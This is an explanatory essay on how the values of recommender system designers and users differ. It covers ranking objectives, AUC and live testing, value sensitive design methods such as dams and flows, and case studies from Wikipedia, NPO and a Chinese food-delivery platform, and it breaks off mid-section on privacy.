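# How the values of recommender system designers and users differ

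## Who builds recommender systems, who uses them, and what each side can measure

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person from a collection too large to look through. The items may be restaurants, films, songs, news stories or posts. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query, so someone who opens an app finds a list already there. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces today's systems to the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s. Most still work by finding patterns across many people, on the principle that those who agreed about one item will probably agree about another.

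The people who build recommender systems mostly work for the companies that run them. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, include engineers, researchers, designers and other members of development teams in this group. Researchers call them practitioners or, more loosely, designers. Users are the people who receive the recommendations. Merchants, musicians and advertisers also have a stake, but they want exposure rather than good recommendations for themselves.

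Practitioners and users often name the same values when asked what a recommender should respect. In *Practitioners Versus Users*, Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners and twenty users of a Chinese platform for restaurants, travel and other local services. Both groups cared about accuracy, privacy and fairness, but they differed over what those words mean and how to tell whether the system meets them. This is partly because the two groups see different parts of the system.

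### One recommendation, stage by stage

When someone opens a food-delivery app, the platform has already removed listings that break its rules, but too many remain for the system to examine closely before the screen loads. The system therefore narrows them in steps.

Matching comes first, using fast, rough methods to pick out anything that might suit the user, such as shops nearby, shops they have used before, and shops popular with people who order similar things. *OneTrans-V2* (ByteDance's Global E-Commerce Recommendation Foundation Team, 2026) describes catalogues of around a billion items. Matching keeps thousands of these, and a preliminary ranking that takes little compute keeps hundreds. The pool is smaller on X, formerly Twitter. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the main feed starts from about 1,700 posts, some by accounts the user follows and the rest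 from elsewhere on the site.

Ranking takes more computation per item. For each remaining shop, models estimate how likely the user is to click, order and so on, and the system combines those estimates into a single score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole. One engineer told Chen and colleagues about a rule that the top ten must include at least three categories, so they can't all be noodle shops.

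If matching misses a shop, that shop never gets a score. The customer ordering lunch can't know it was an option, and the practitioner has no record of how the customer would have reacted to it.

Some companies now replace these stages with one generative model that produces recommendations directly. ByteDance's team kept the stages but runs them through a single model, with a setting that can shift matching toward different business objectives without retraining. In both designs, someone still has to define a good result.

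### The ranking objective

A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity it maximises when it orders items. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of predicted behaviours:

score = w1·p(click) + w2·p(purchase) + ...

Each p is the predicted probability that this person will take the action in brackets, and each w is the weight given to that action. Real systems predict many more actions and often add other signals, such as the credibility of a news source.

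The invented numbers below show what a weight does. Many people tap on the dessert shop's attractive photographs, while the noodle shop gets fewer taps but more orders. The weight on clicks stays at 1.

| | p(click) | p(purchase) | Score if w2 = 2 | Score if w2 = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dessert shop | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Noodle shop | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 1.02 |

The dessert shop ranks first until w2 exceeds 4.5, and then the noodle shop does. The customer is the same in both cases, and the predictions could be perfect in both.

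In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a study of X's published code, Li and Gao (2026) describe predicting a user's reactions as forecasting and setting the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". They also point out that adding the weighted predictions lets any behaviour substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so enough predicted clicks can make up for a lack of purchases. X kept the additive form when it published a new version of its system in January 2026. In *UniRec*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, also locate the decision in how the predictions are combined, and note that this step determines which videos survive each stage. Their illustrative formula uses weights of 1.5 for a click, 2.0 for a like and 3.0 for a long view.

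Early systems relied on hand-written formulas, with search procedures to tune the coefficients, but newer ones learn the weights from data. Designers must still use their judgment to choose the reward these systems learn from. Kong and colleagues give the example of watch time. A long video can earn a higher reward just by being long, so a system trained on watch time may promote long videos as a group without getting better at telling which of them a person would prefer. They address this by comparing each video with others of similar length.

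Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *DrEM*, another paper from Kuaishou, that recommender systems use predicted behaviours as a proxy for satisfaction because true satisfaction is hard to observe. Likes and comments are sparse, and no one has reacted to a video that the system never showed. The industry calls recorded behaviour, such as clicks, purchases, comments and time spent, "engagement". Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or some other party. Under that definition, a click can count as engagement because it is valuable to the company, even if it wasn't valuable to the person who clicked.

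### How practitioners judge a model

Practitioners test a new model on past records before any user sees its output. The most common metric in this offline evaluation is AUC, or "area under the curve". *DAIAN* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks, explains it as the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive item (something the user liked) above a randomly chosen negative one (something the user disliked).

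A model ranks five shops, of which a user liked the first and third and disliked the others. Pairing each liked shop with each disliked one gives six pairs. The first shop ranks above all three disliked shops, and the third ranks above two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ordering would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. A tie counts as half a correct pair.

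Calling a clicked item "liked" treats a click as evidence of liking. *Progressive Learning from Content to Relevance to Personalization for CTR Prediction* (2026) defines positive items as those people clicked and negative items as those they saw but did not click. Yet one engineer described AUC to Chen and colleagues in terms of what the user "likes" and "dislikes". A missing click also doesn't show how strongly someone dislikes an item. One user in Chen and colleagues' study said that seeing a certain food in the list could put them off eating altogether, but AUC would treat it like any other item they scrolled past.

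Ordinary AUC pools all users' records, so it compares one person's clicked items with another person's skipped ones, although no user chooses between them. A model can raise its score just by learning that some people click on nearly everything. Per-user AUC (GAUC, or "GUC" to the engineers Chen and colleagues interviewed) scores each person's list separately and then averages the results. *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting purchases and other conversions, reports that per-user AUC tracks live performance more closely than ordinary AUC does.

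The average still counts heavy users more, because *DAIAN* weights each person by the number of items they saw and *MAC* by the number of clicks they made. It leaves out anyone who clicked on nothing, because they have no liked items to form pairs with. These people presumably include some of those the system served worst.

A model that does well offline goes on to an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of the system. The usual measures are the click-through rate (the share of displayed items that people click) and the purchase or conversion rate (the share of visits or clicks that end in a purchase). An engineer told Chen and colleagues that offline results only determine whether a model may enter the live test, and that it ships based on the live results.

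Offline and live results can look very different. *MT-STAR* (Mo, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a new hotel recommender at Meituan, a large Chinese platform for local services. In offline tests, the hotel a person had ordered was among its top thirty candidates about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for an older method. In the live test, the share of visitors who completed a transaction rose by 0.26% relative to the control group. The two figures are not directly comparable, because later ranking stages, prices and travel plans also affect whether a person books. Even so, practitioners cannot assume that an offline gain will carry over to live use. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) call the link between offline and live results "a critical challenge". They ran a large live experiment at the German retailer OTTO to find which offline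 measures matched real clicks and sales.

The measures used in live tests mostly reflect what the company wants. *Multimodal Generative Retrieval Model with Staged Pretraining for Food Delivery on Meituan* (2026) reports a week-long test on 10% of traffic, judged by revenue, click-through rate, clicks and cost per click. It counts a rise in any of these as an improvement, although advertisers pay the cost per click. Kuaishou reported watch time and active users for *UniRec*, and ByteDance's team reported the value of goods sold. One partial exception is the delivery service described in *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026), which also tracked how often customers ordered from a store for the first time. That is closer to what a bored customer might ask for. The rate rose by 5.5% in the first test, while advertising revenue fell.

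### What a user can observe

A user sees only their own list and knows what resulted from it. The users in the study by Chen and colleagues judged accuracy by things like whether something interesting appeared in the first five or ten places, how long they took to find a good meal, and how much of the list they would never buy. One user said it made no difference if the shop they wanted moved up or down a little, but AUC would change whenever that move took the shop past one they had skipped.

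Users also know things that no log contains, such as whether they ordered in a hurry, settled for the least bad option, or regretted the meal. But they cannot see the list that another version of the recommender would have given them, or tell whether other users also had a bad week of recommendations.

Access to the code would only partly help. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's published code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. European law requires platforms to describe their main recommendation parameters in plain language, but users cannot tell from a description what they would otherwise have seen.

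### Values, preferences and metrics

Chen defines a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", as do Stray and colleagues. The wording comes from work on value sensitive design, a method for identifying the values a technology affects and using them to design or evaluate it. A preference is narrower and may last only an evening, while a metric is a computed number. For example, a person who values their health may still prefer fried chicken tonight, and if they order it, the platform's metric will count the order.

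Practitioners learn what users want by observing their behaviour (revealed preference) or by asking them (stated preference). Stray and colleagues list cognitive biases, missing information, coercion and lowered expectations among the reasons behaviour may not match underlying preferences. Survey answers can also mislead, because they shift with the wording of the question and with people's wish to look good. Since surveys reach only a tiny fraction of users, some companies train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

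A metric can also be less accurate for some groups of users than for others. If older people read more slowly, time spent on an article will overstate how satisfied they are. And once a team uses a metric to decide which models to ship, people start optimizing for the metric instead of the value it was meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A practitioner and a user who disagree about whether a recommender is accurate may therefore both value accuracy but judge it from different evidence.

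### Three meanings of "designers' values"

Ekstrand and colleagues write that the values of the design team or the platform currently take priority. These two sets of values may be quite different, and "designers' values" can mean the staff's personal priorities, the standards of their profession, or their employer's goals as built into the system.

Personal priorities are what an engineer or product manager cares about as an individual. Interviews and surveys are the natural way to learn about them, preferably with the answers kept from the employer. If the gap between designers and users comes from these priorities, it makes sense to hire different people or to bring users into the design work, as Ekstrand and colleagues propose.

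Professional standards are what the field accepts as good work. AUC is one, since competing companies report it in their papers and engineers can keep using it when they change jobs. The standard applies largely regardless of who does the work. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that completed 636 experiments on recommender models in about 25 days. Of these experiments, 560 beat the existing model's AUC. People set the goals and constraints and controlled deployment, but the agents used the same measure an engineer would have used. Evidence about such standards comes from papers, benchmarks and comparisons across companies. Fixing a poor standard requires a better measure, along with reviewers and managers who insist on it.

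Employers' goals are reflected in the weights, in the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, and in what a company does when two metrics conflict. Code, internal documents and records of past decisions are better evidence of these goals than interviews, because staff may not know everything relevant or may not be free to discuss it. Replacing the engineers would change little if their successors had to raise the same watch-time figure, but changing the objective, the business incentives behind it or the law might have more effect.

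In practice, personal convictions, professional habits and company policy are hard to tell apart. One engineer told Chen and colleagues that accuracy matters most because it "directly relates to commercial benefits and determines user experiences". The interview alone doesn't show which of the three explains this view. Comparing engineers at employers with different goals would help. Sweden's public broadcaster, according to Stray and colleagues, asks its editors to rate each story for importance and public service value. If engineers there judged a recommender much as its users do, while engineers with similar training at a shopping platform did not, the employer's goals would be the more likely source of the gap. If both groups of engineers differed from their users in the same way, the profession would be the more likely source.

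## How value sensitive design is used to evaluate a recommender

Batya Friedman, an information scientist at the University of Washington, has developed value sensitive design with collaborators since the mid-1990s. Other researchers were already studying values such as privacy, trust and ownership one at a time, and Friedman's group wanted a single framework for all of them. The standard account is *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, a 2006 chapter by Friedman, Kahn and Borning. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) reports that by October 2017 a Google Scholar search for "value sensitive design" returned more than 3,500 works. The survey describes 14 techniques, ranging from interviews to sketching exercises and a deck of cards.

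Friedman's group developed these techniques on web browsers, pacemakers, office displays and city planning software, so they need some adapting for a recommender. A food-delivery app is a convenient example.

### Who has a stake

Direct stakeholders are people or organisations that interact with a system or its output. The system also affects indirect stakeholders, who interact with neither. In Friedman and colleagues' example of computerised medical records, designers often paid attention to the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who used the records, but too little to the patients, who did not use them.

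In a food-delivery app, the recommender's direct stakeholders include customers and the restaurant managers who check where their restaurants appear. Couriers are indirect stakeholders because they never see a customer's list but are affected by it. If the app starts favouring restaurants across a river, for example, couriers have to cross it more often. Other indirect stakeholders include nearby restaurants that have not joined the platform, which may lose lunch trade, and customers' children, who eat what their parents order.

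Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly, as it would couriers, and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. The categories describe roles, so a courier who orders dinner through the app is both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. The evaluator then lists the benefits and harms for each group and matches them to values. For instance, extra miles in the rain would be matched to couriers' welfare.

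### Three kinds of investigation

Conceptual investigations consist largely of defining terms. Friedman and colleagues use "trust" to show why this matters. A well-known report on computer security applied the word to systems that perform as expected, meaning that they are correct, secure and reliable. Friedman and colleagues apply it to a relationship between people, in which someone is vulnerable to harm from others but believes they would not cause it even though they could. A food-delivery app that never loses an order might meet the first definition but fail the second if it quietly promotes the meals that earn it the highest commission.

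In value sensitive design, autonomy means people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. A customer might be trying to eat less fried food but give in on Friday nights. A recommender that learns from Friday's order and shows fried chicken first on Saturday works against the customer's autonomy in this sense, even though nobody forced them to order anything. An engineer who took autonomy to mean a free choice from the list would find nothing wrong, yet the engineer and the customer could both honestly say they value autonomy.

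Empirical investigations study the people around the technology, using any method from social science. Researchers might ask how people understand a value, what they would give up for it, and whether they act as they say they do. Friedman and colleagues also include organisations' training, reward structures and economic incentives. For the food app, researchers would ask customers about their dinners and also ask product managers how their bonuses work.

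Direct questions about values often work poorly, because people hold ideas that they cannot easily put into words. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking about a concrete situation and then asking "Why?" more than once. In their example, an older person doesn't mind relatives knowing that visitors have come, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. After a second "Why?", the person explains that there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues adds a technique for finding where a judgment changes: varying the amount or detail of information step by step. An interviewer could ask whether the food app may use last week's orders, then last year's, then only those placed after midnight.

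Technical investigations examine the technology itself. Friedman's group holds that a design makes some activities easier and others harder without determining how people will use it. A screwdriver works well for turning screws and passably for digging up weeds, but poorly as a ladle. In the food app, an evaluator would check whether the ranking objective gives weight to anything besides clicks and orders, whether a customer can rule out a dish, and whether the matching stage ever reaches shops the customer hasn't tried. If the software has nowhere to store "I'm trying to cut down", it cannot act on that wish, even if its engineers want it to.

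Researchers move back and forth between the three. In an early project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer, Friedman and colleagues first divided informed consent into five parts: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They used these to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default and did not tell users about potential harms. The team then modified the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. While testing this, they found that people stop paying attention to constant requests for consent, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

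### Existing systems and new ones

The cookie project first evaluated existing products and then redesigned one. Chen and Zhu (2018) divided evaluation and redesign between two studies in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*. In the first, they analysed the stakeholders and values of an existing learning analytics tool and found tensions that later versions would have to address. In the second, they applied value sensitive design in full.

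An evaluator of a running recommender can study real behaviour and complaints, which the designer of a new one cannot. But the evaluator is also limited by earlier design decisions. If the app never recorded which restaurants it considered and dropped, nobody can later work out whether it gave new ones a fair chance, whereas someone designing the app from scratch can decide to keep that record.

Friedman's group prefers to start considering values early in the design. One of its main cases is UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a city would grow under different policies. Some residents cared about walkable neighbourhoods, and simulating journeys on foot requires a finer map than simulating car trips. A team that learned of this value late would have had to rework the model.

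Value source analysis also came from the UrbanSim project. It is the technique most relevant to whether a gap in values comes from designers or from their employer. It separates the values a project has committed to, the values its designers hold, and the values of other stakeholders. UrbanSim's designers tended to favour environmental protection, but the project had promised to treat economic development and other concerns even-handedly. According to the 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues, the team scheduled regular design reviews to keep that promise.

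At a company, the project's values would roughly match the employer's goals. But the survey groups "personal or professional values" together as designer values, so an analysis that followed it strictly would not show whether an engineer's faith in click prediction comes from personal conviction or professional training.

### Value dams and flows

In 2007, Miller, Friedman and colleagues proposed a way to choose among features once researchers know what people want and fear. They were working on a system for sharing knowledge and code inside a large software company. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, designers first drop the "value dams", which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. From the remaining options, they favour the "value flows", which a good percentage of stakeholders find appealing. The right threshold for a dam is an open research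 question, and projects have used roughly 7–10%.

Researchers later used the technique with patients who had implanted heart devices. They showed the patients mock-ups of possible security measures, including a bracelet and a tattoo that carried the device's password, and ruled out those the patients found objectionable.

Suppose a food-delivery platform surveys 200 customers about four possible features. It sets the dam threshold at 10% and, because there is no standard threshold for a flow, chooses 50%. These numbers are invented.

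| Proposed feature | Strongly object | Want it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide dishes the customer has ruled out | 1% | 64% |
| Explain why each shop is on the list | 2% | 41% |
| Show what friends ordered | 9% | 31% |
| Guess health problems from past orders and suggest suitable meals | 22% | 57% |

Hiding dishes is a flow, so the platform should build it. The platform may also add explanations, but they have no priority. It should not build the health feature, although most customers want it, because support cannot make up for strong objections the way clicks can make up for other terms in an additive ranking objective. A designer who subtracted objections from support would give the health feature 35 points and the friends feature 22, and would build the health feature first.

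The friends feature passes at 10% of customers but would fail at 7%. A survey of 200 respondents is too small to determine whether it passes, because a result of 9% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 5% to 13%.

The outcome also depends on whose answers the platform counts. Suppose a fifth feature ranks shops by promised delivery time, and the platform asks 20 couriers about it as well as the 200 customers. Four customers (2%) strongly object, and so do twelve couriers (60%), who expect pressure to ride faster. If the platform pools the answers, 16 of 220 people (7.3%) strongly object and the feature passes at the 10% threshold, although it would fail by a wide margin among couriers if the groups were counted separately. Friedman and colleagues refer only to a percentage of stakeholders, so the evaluator has to decide whether to pool the groups.

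A value dam doesn't have to end the discussion, because Friedman's group treats most conflicts between values as constraints to design around. Interviews might show that the customers who oppose the health feature fear that insurers will see its guesses. The platform could then run a new survey on a version that is off by default and keeps the guesses on the customer's phone. Changing the rules around a system can also help. Miller's team considered anonymous posting alongside a management policy on whether contributions to the knowledge base should count in annual performance reviews.

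### A live test on Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, used value sensitive design to build a working recommender for the English-language Wikipedia. It suggested newcomers whom the organisers of WikiProjects might invite to join. WikiProjects are groups of volunteer editors who look after a topic such as medicine or military history, and they were short of members. The number of projects had peaked at about 2,157, but only 506 were active in July 2017.

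The method has five steps:

1. Identify the stakeholders and learn their values and goals.
2. Choose algorithms and build prototypes.
3. Work out acceptable ways to recruit participants and gather feedback.
4. Deploy the algorithms and refine them.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the result, whether it is accurate, and how it affects the community.

Zhu and colleagues describe the usual way to build such a system as choosing something to predict and then training a model on past data.

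For the first step, the researchers posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects responded. Organisers tended to prefer experienced editors, but Wikipedia as a whole also needed beginners to stay. Some organisers thought shared interests were the best sign of a good fit, although an analysis of 15 years of data had found that newcomers with personal ties to members also thrived. The researchers relied on earlier studies to identify newcomers' needs and did not survey newcomers themselves.

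The team then followed a procedure much like dams and flows. They dropped automatic invitations because organisers wanted to decide for themselves whom to invite. One organiser wrote that the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm". Where people had different preferences but no strong objections, the team built several versions side by side. Two algorithms matched editors to projects by interest, and two matched them by their links to current members. The team also ranked beginners separately so that experienced editors would not crowd them out.

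The researchers ran the tool for six months and changed it in response to organisers' complaints. They added filters after the first batch of recommendations included people whom Wikipedia had blocked or warned for vandalism. They also rewrote the explanations, which organisers had found unhelpful. Sixteen organisers representing 18 projects used the tool, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations.

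The best algorithm simply counted a person's recent edits on the project's topic. Organisers rated its suggestions 3.24 out of 5 on average and invited 47% of them. The algorithm based on conversations with current members averaged 2.33, and organisers invited 22% of its suggestions. They invited beginners about as often as experienced newcomers (32% against 34%), although some organisers had said in the survey that they preferred experienced newcomers. Those organisers may not have used the tool, but a team relying on the survey alone might still have left beginners out.

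Experienced newcomers who received invitations became more active in the projects than a baseline group. This is evidence that the tool worked, but it is weaker evidence for the method behind it. All four algorithms came out of the same process, so their ratings don't show how a recommender built in the usual way would have done. The researchers admit in a GroupLens blog post about the study, *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), that they may offer "more questions than answers" on some of the method's challenges.

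### Pluriformity at a Dutch broadcaster

Wikipedia's organisers could tell the researchers directly what they wanted, but staff at NPO, which oversees public broadcasting in the Netherlands, had trouble explaining to one another what they wanted. Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten carried out a value source analysis, described in *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, while NPO was redesigning the recommender for its video site, NPO Start. They attended design meetings, read internal documents, and interviewed viewers and people involved in the project. At the time, staff chose most of the site's recommendations by hand. An algorithm supplied a small part of them, only for the minority of visitors who had an account.

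The leading value in the redesign was "pluriformity", which roughly means a balanced variety of views. The project team spent a lot of meeting time discussing exactly what it meant for a recommender. The existing algorithm weighed five factors: novelty, click-through rate, personalisation, the fraction of a programme that people watched, and "public values". The public values factor came from users' ratings of programmes on eight values, including pluriformity. If the five factors counted equally, and the eight values did too, pluriformity would make up one fortieth of the score.

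The developers did not know how to turn pluriformity into code and did not see that as their responsibility. Their colleagues struggled to supply a definition programmers could use, partly because they knew little about what programmers needed. Most of the viewers Harbers and colleagues interviewed wanted personalised recommendations, but they knew the word "pluriformity" only vaguely or not at all.

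The organisation was publicly funded and had no sales target, yet its algorithm barely reflected its main stated value. Harbers and colleagues suggest that the groups differed in knowledge, culture and language, and that dividing staff into teams by expertise may have widened these differences. They also criticise value sensitive design for treating "the designer" as a single role, when a recommender's designers may include several teams that don't understand each other.

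The evidence about viewers is weaker. Harbers and colleagues do not report how many viewers they interviewed, and someone who has never heard of pluriformity may still want to see programmes from several points of view. An indirect question of the kind Friedman recommends, about particular programmes, would have tested this better. Harbers and colleagues call their analysis a first step and report no change to the live recommender.

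### Lists of values and models that vote

An evaluator can also start from an existing list of values. Stray and colleagues made one for recommenders by combining four sources: a survey of AI ethics policies, a large user research project at the BBC, a set of well-being measures, and a process for ethical system design. They added ideas from virtue ethics, feminist care ethics and African philosophy, and known problems such as polarization. About 40 members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, universities and civil society organisations, then chose a type of recommender, rated how important each value was for it, and discussed the results at a workshop.

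Six of the paper's 21 authors worked at Meta, Google or Spotify. Ordinary users contributed mainly through the BBC's research. The final list of values gives example metrics and design changes for each one, so it is useful as a checklist, but the project did not change any live system.

Stray and colleagues do not rank the values, and some of their examples show that doing so would be hard. Suppose a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder, and that person asks for dieting videos. Showing the videos would respect the person's control over the feed, but withholding them might better protect the person's well-being.

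*WeBuildAI* offers a more direct way to settle such conflicts. In this framework for community decisions, each participant builds a computational model of their own views, and the models then vote on the participants' behalf. The researchers applied it to a service that transports donated food, where efficiency and equity can conflict because the nearest charity may not be the one that most needs the food. With dams and flows, people judge a feature once, before anyone builds it, whereas the models can keep voting for as long as the service runs. Ekstrand and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2025, to involve users in the design of recommenders, but did not test it.

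### Choosing between values

An evaluator who has done all this may have a dozen values and no principle for choosing between them. The philosopher Brey (2009) classes value sensitive design as an approach within computer science, not ethics. Friedman's group itself accepts that facts about what people want do not establish what anyone ought to do. Another philosopher, Noëmi Manders-Huits, objects to defining values as whatever people consider important in life, because this risks confusing moral values with preferences.

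The dams and flows technique is open to the same criticism, because it counts strong objections without weighing the reasons for them. Suppose a food app plans to remove allergy warnings from its recommendations to save space. Under this technique, the plan would go ahead if only the 3% of customers with serious allergies objected, but a new colour scheme would be rejected if 12% strongly disliked it.

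Friedman and David Hendry responded in a 2019 book by committing the method to at least human well-being, justice and dignity. Those values would be enough to justify keeping the allergy warnings. They help less with the delivery-time feature, since customers who can't leave home and couriers on wet roads both have a claim to well-being. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), a report from a meeting of 41 researchers, lists the role of ethical theory among the field's open questions.

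The UrbanSim team committed to only three values, fairness, accountability and democracy, and let stakeholders judge the simulated cities by whatever else they cared about. Experiments that rank feeds by values users choose take a similar approach. This approach works better for a personal feed than for couriers, who have to live with the results of other people's settings.

Critics have also objected to the lists of values. A 2006 chapter by Friedman and colleagues includes a table of 13, from human welfare and privacy to courtesy and calmness. Friedman and colleagues hold that certain values are universal, although cultures express them differently. For example, Inuit families living in an igloo have customs that protect some forms of privacy without separate rooms. Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche argued in 2009 that such a list raises the standing of the values on it, according to a 2021 report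 by Friedman and colleagues.

Friedman's group described the table as a prompt for thinking and said it was incomplete, and Stray and colleagues likewise deny that their list is universal. These disclaimers make the lists less dogmatic, but an evaluator short of time will probably still look only for the listed values. Pluriformity, for example, is not among the 13 values, and Harbers and colleagues found it by reading NPO's documents and sitting in its meetings.

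Friedman and colleagues observe that people tend to find agreement across cultures when they describe a value abstractly, and differences when they describe it through particular acts. The same probably holds for comparisons of engineers and customers. Both groups told Chen and colleagues that privacy matters, but this is weak evidence that they want the same thing. Researchers have to ask about a specific practice, such as the use of midnight orders, to reveal a disagreement.

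### Who gets heard, and who can refuse

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 report that researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order and how, and that work on value sensitive design has mostly not dealt with power directly. Researchers made such choices in the recommender projects. Zhu and colleagues surveyed organisers and relied on earlier studies for newcomers, while Stray and colleagues consulted members of an organisation that most recommender users have probably never heard of.

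In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues tell designers to justify whom they include and whom they leave out, and to describe their own backgrounds. Researchers on a project about the Rwandan genocide tribunal, for example, stated their professions, their countries and their independence from the Rwandan government. Such disclosure makes researchers' choices easier to criticise, but it doesn't give couriers any say over a food delivery app. Letting couriers build models that vote on their behalf would give them some say, although somebody must still choose who gets to build a model.

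Even a fair and thorough analysis may have little influence on a company's commercial goals. Friedman and colleagues hope that attention to values will bring a company revenue and loyal customers, but they accept that values may conflict with economic objectives. Boeing staff told them that engineers might like to build airliners without passenger windows, because windows add to construction costs and fuel use. Friedman and colleagues argue that the method can still help in such cases by producing an alternative. If a standards committee says that a protocol with serious privacy problems is the only reasonable choice, its opponents can point to a worked-out design that avoids them. Likewise, a food platform would find it harder to defend its ranking if someone had shown that a different one lost few orders and saved couriers many miles, though the platform could still refuse to change it.

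Zhu and colleagues had practical as well as ethical reasons to listen when Wikipedia organisers said they did not want automatic invitations. Editors had fought the Wikimedia Foundation over a new image viewer in 2014, and by 2017 the site's policy warned that researchers could lose their editing privileges if their research was disruptive. People who use a delivery platform have less leverage. A dissatisfied customer can delete the app, but a courier who depends on it for income may not be able to do even that.

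Paid placement would be a harder test. If more than 10% of customers strongly objected to restaurants paying for a higher position on the list, then under dams and flows the company would have to drop the practice and lose the income from it. None of these projects required a company to give up income in this way. Wikipedia and NPO do not depend on sales, and the knowledge base that Miller's team worked on served the software company's own employees.

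## Interviews with engineers and users of one Chinese commerce platform

Chen and colleagues studied a local-services platform that, unlike Wikipedia and NPO, depends on sales. They do not name it, but they give Meituan, which had 510.6 million paying users in 2020, as an example of the type. Customers on these platforms can search, but most choose from the shops the recommender shows them.

### How the study worked

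The researchers first drew up a list of values from earlier work on recommenders and discussed it with two focus groups of six or seven people. Each group included at least two practitioners, two researchers in human-computer interaction, and two frequent users who described themselves as sensitive to values. Every value that either group wanted to keep stayed on the list.

Researchers interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners in April and May 2021, for 30 to 75 minutes each. The practitioners were six algorithm engineers, two product managers and two software architects, all from the same platform. The final five values were recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness.

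The two groups answered different questions. Practitioners explained how they understood, supported and measured each value, while users discussed how well the system supported it and what they expected instead. This probably partly explains why practitioners tended to list their efforts and users tended to list what was wrong.

Chen and colleagues report tensions over all five values, but the causes differ. Sometimes engineers and users want different things. Sometimes they want the same thing, but the company has failed to provide it. In other cases, users suspect the system of something that neither they nor the researchers have checked. Better engineering can fix the company's failures to deliver, but it won't settle a conflict over what the product is for, and it may do little about users' suspicion of the company's motives.

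### Recommendation quality

Practitioners put accuracy first and measured it with AUC and click-through rate, while users judged it from experience. The metrics did not account for differences in users' patience. Some users compared more than 30 shops before choosing, and others looked at five at most. One lawyer chose from the top of the list when busy but browsed for much longer when free. A patient customer can easily find a good restaurant in eighth place and a hurried one is unlikely to see it, but AUC gives the list the same score for both. A few users paid less attention to the top positions, out of habit or distrust, so moving the best match to first place could make them less likely to notice it.

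Practitioners also distinguished diversity from novelty. Diversity is how much the items in one list differ from each other, and novelty is how much they differ from what the user has already seen or bought. Diversity is fairly easy to measure. Engineers count the categories in a list or calculate its entropy, which rises as the items spread more evenly across categories:

H = −Σ p·log₂(p)

Here p is each category's share of the list. Suppose two lists of ten shops both cover four categories. The first has seven noodle shops and one shop from each of the other three categories, so its entropy is about 1.36. The second has three shops in each of two categories and two in each of the others, so its entropy is about 1.97. The second list is more diverse by this measure, even if the customer would never eat at most of its shops.

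Some users noticed that their lists covered several categories but called the result messy. One user, a counsellor, said the system pushed so many categories they would never order from that they wanted to leave the platform. Several users wanted variety within the range of things they liked, arranged to match how they make decisions. The engineers wanted variety too, so the problem was in how the system provided it.

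Practitioners and users differed more on novelty. The practitioners had no good metric for it and left direct improvements for future work. Users did not separate novelty from diversity, and almost all of them strongly wanted "something different". One, an algorithm researcher, had stayed in the same place so long that they had tried most of the shops on the list. A teacher sometimes wanted unfamiliar food more than an accurate recommendation, because they already knew their favourites.

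The practitioners understood that bored customers leave. One engineer said that accuracy brings purchases in the short term but monotonous lists drive people away over time, and the company has to balance the two. The difference in priorities may therefore come less from engineers' personal tastes than from what they can measure. The algorithm researcher pointed out that a user might see a new dish, remember it, and order it only when they next wanted a change. If that took three weeks, the recommendation would count as a failure in a one-week live test.

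Leaving novelty unmeasured is a business decision as well as a technical one, though, because a company could run longer tests or choose a different measure. For example, the delivery service in *Balancing Trial and Reorder* tracked first-time orders from a store, which are at least a rough measure of novelty.

### Privacy

Practitioners and users defined privacy in nearly the same way. Practitioners counted names, gender, phone numbers, locations and past activity in the app as private information. Engineers said that the company collects this information only after users accept its terms, and that it removes identifying details before the data reaches the recommender.

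Removing a customer's name protects against one kind of harm, but a recommender can still profile the customer without it. If an anonymous record shows that a customer orders 90-yuan dinners to an expensive office district and never uses a coupon, the recommender can infer that this customer is well off and show them expensive restaurants.

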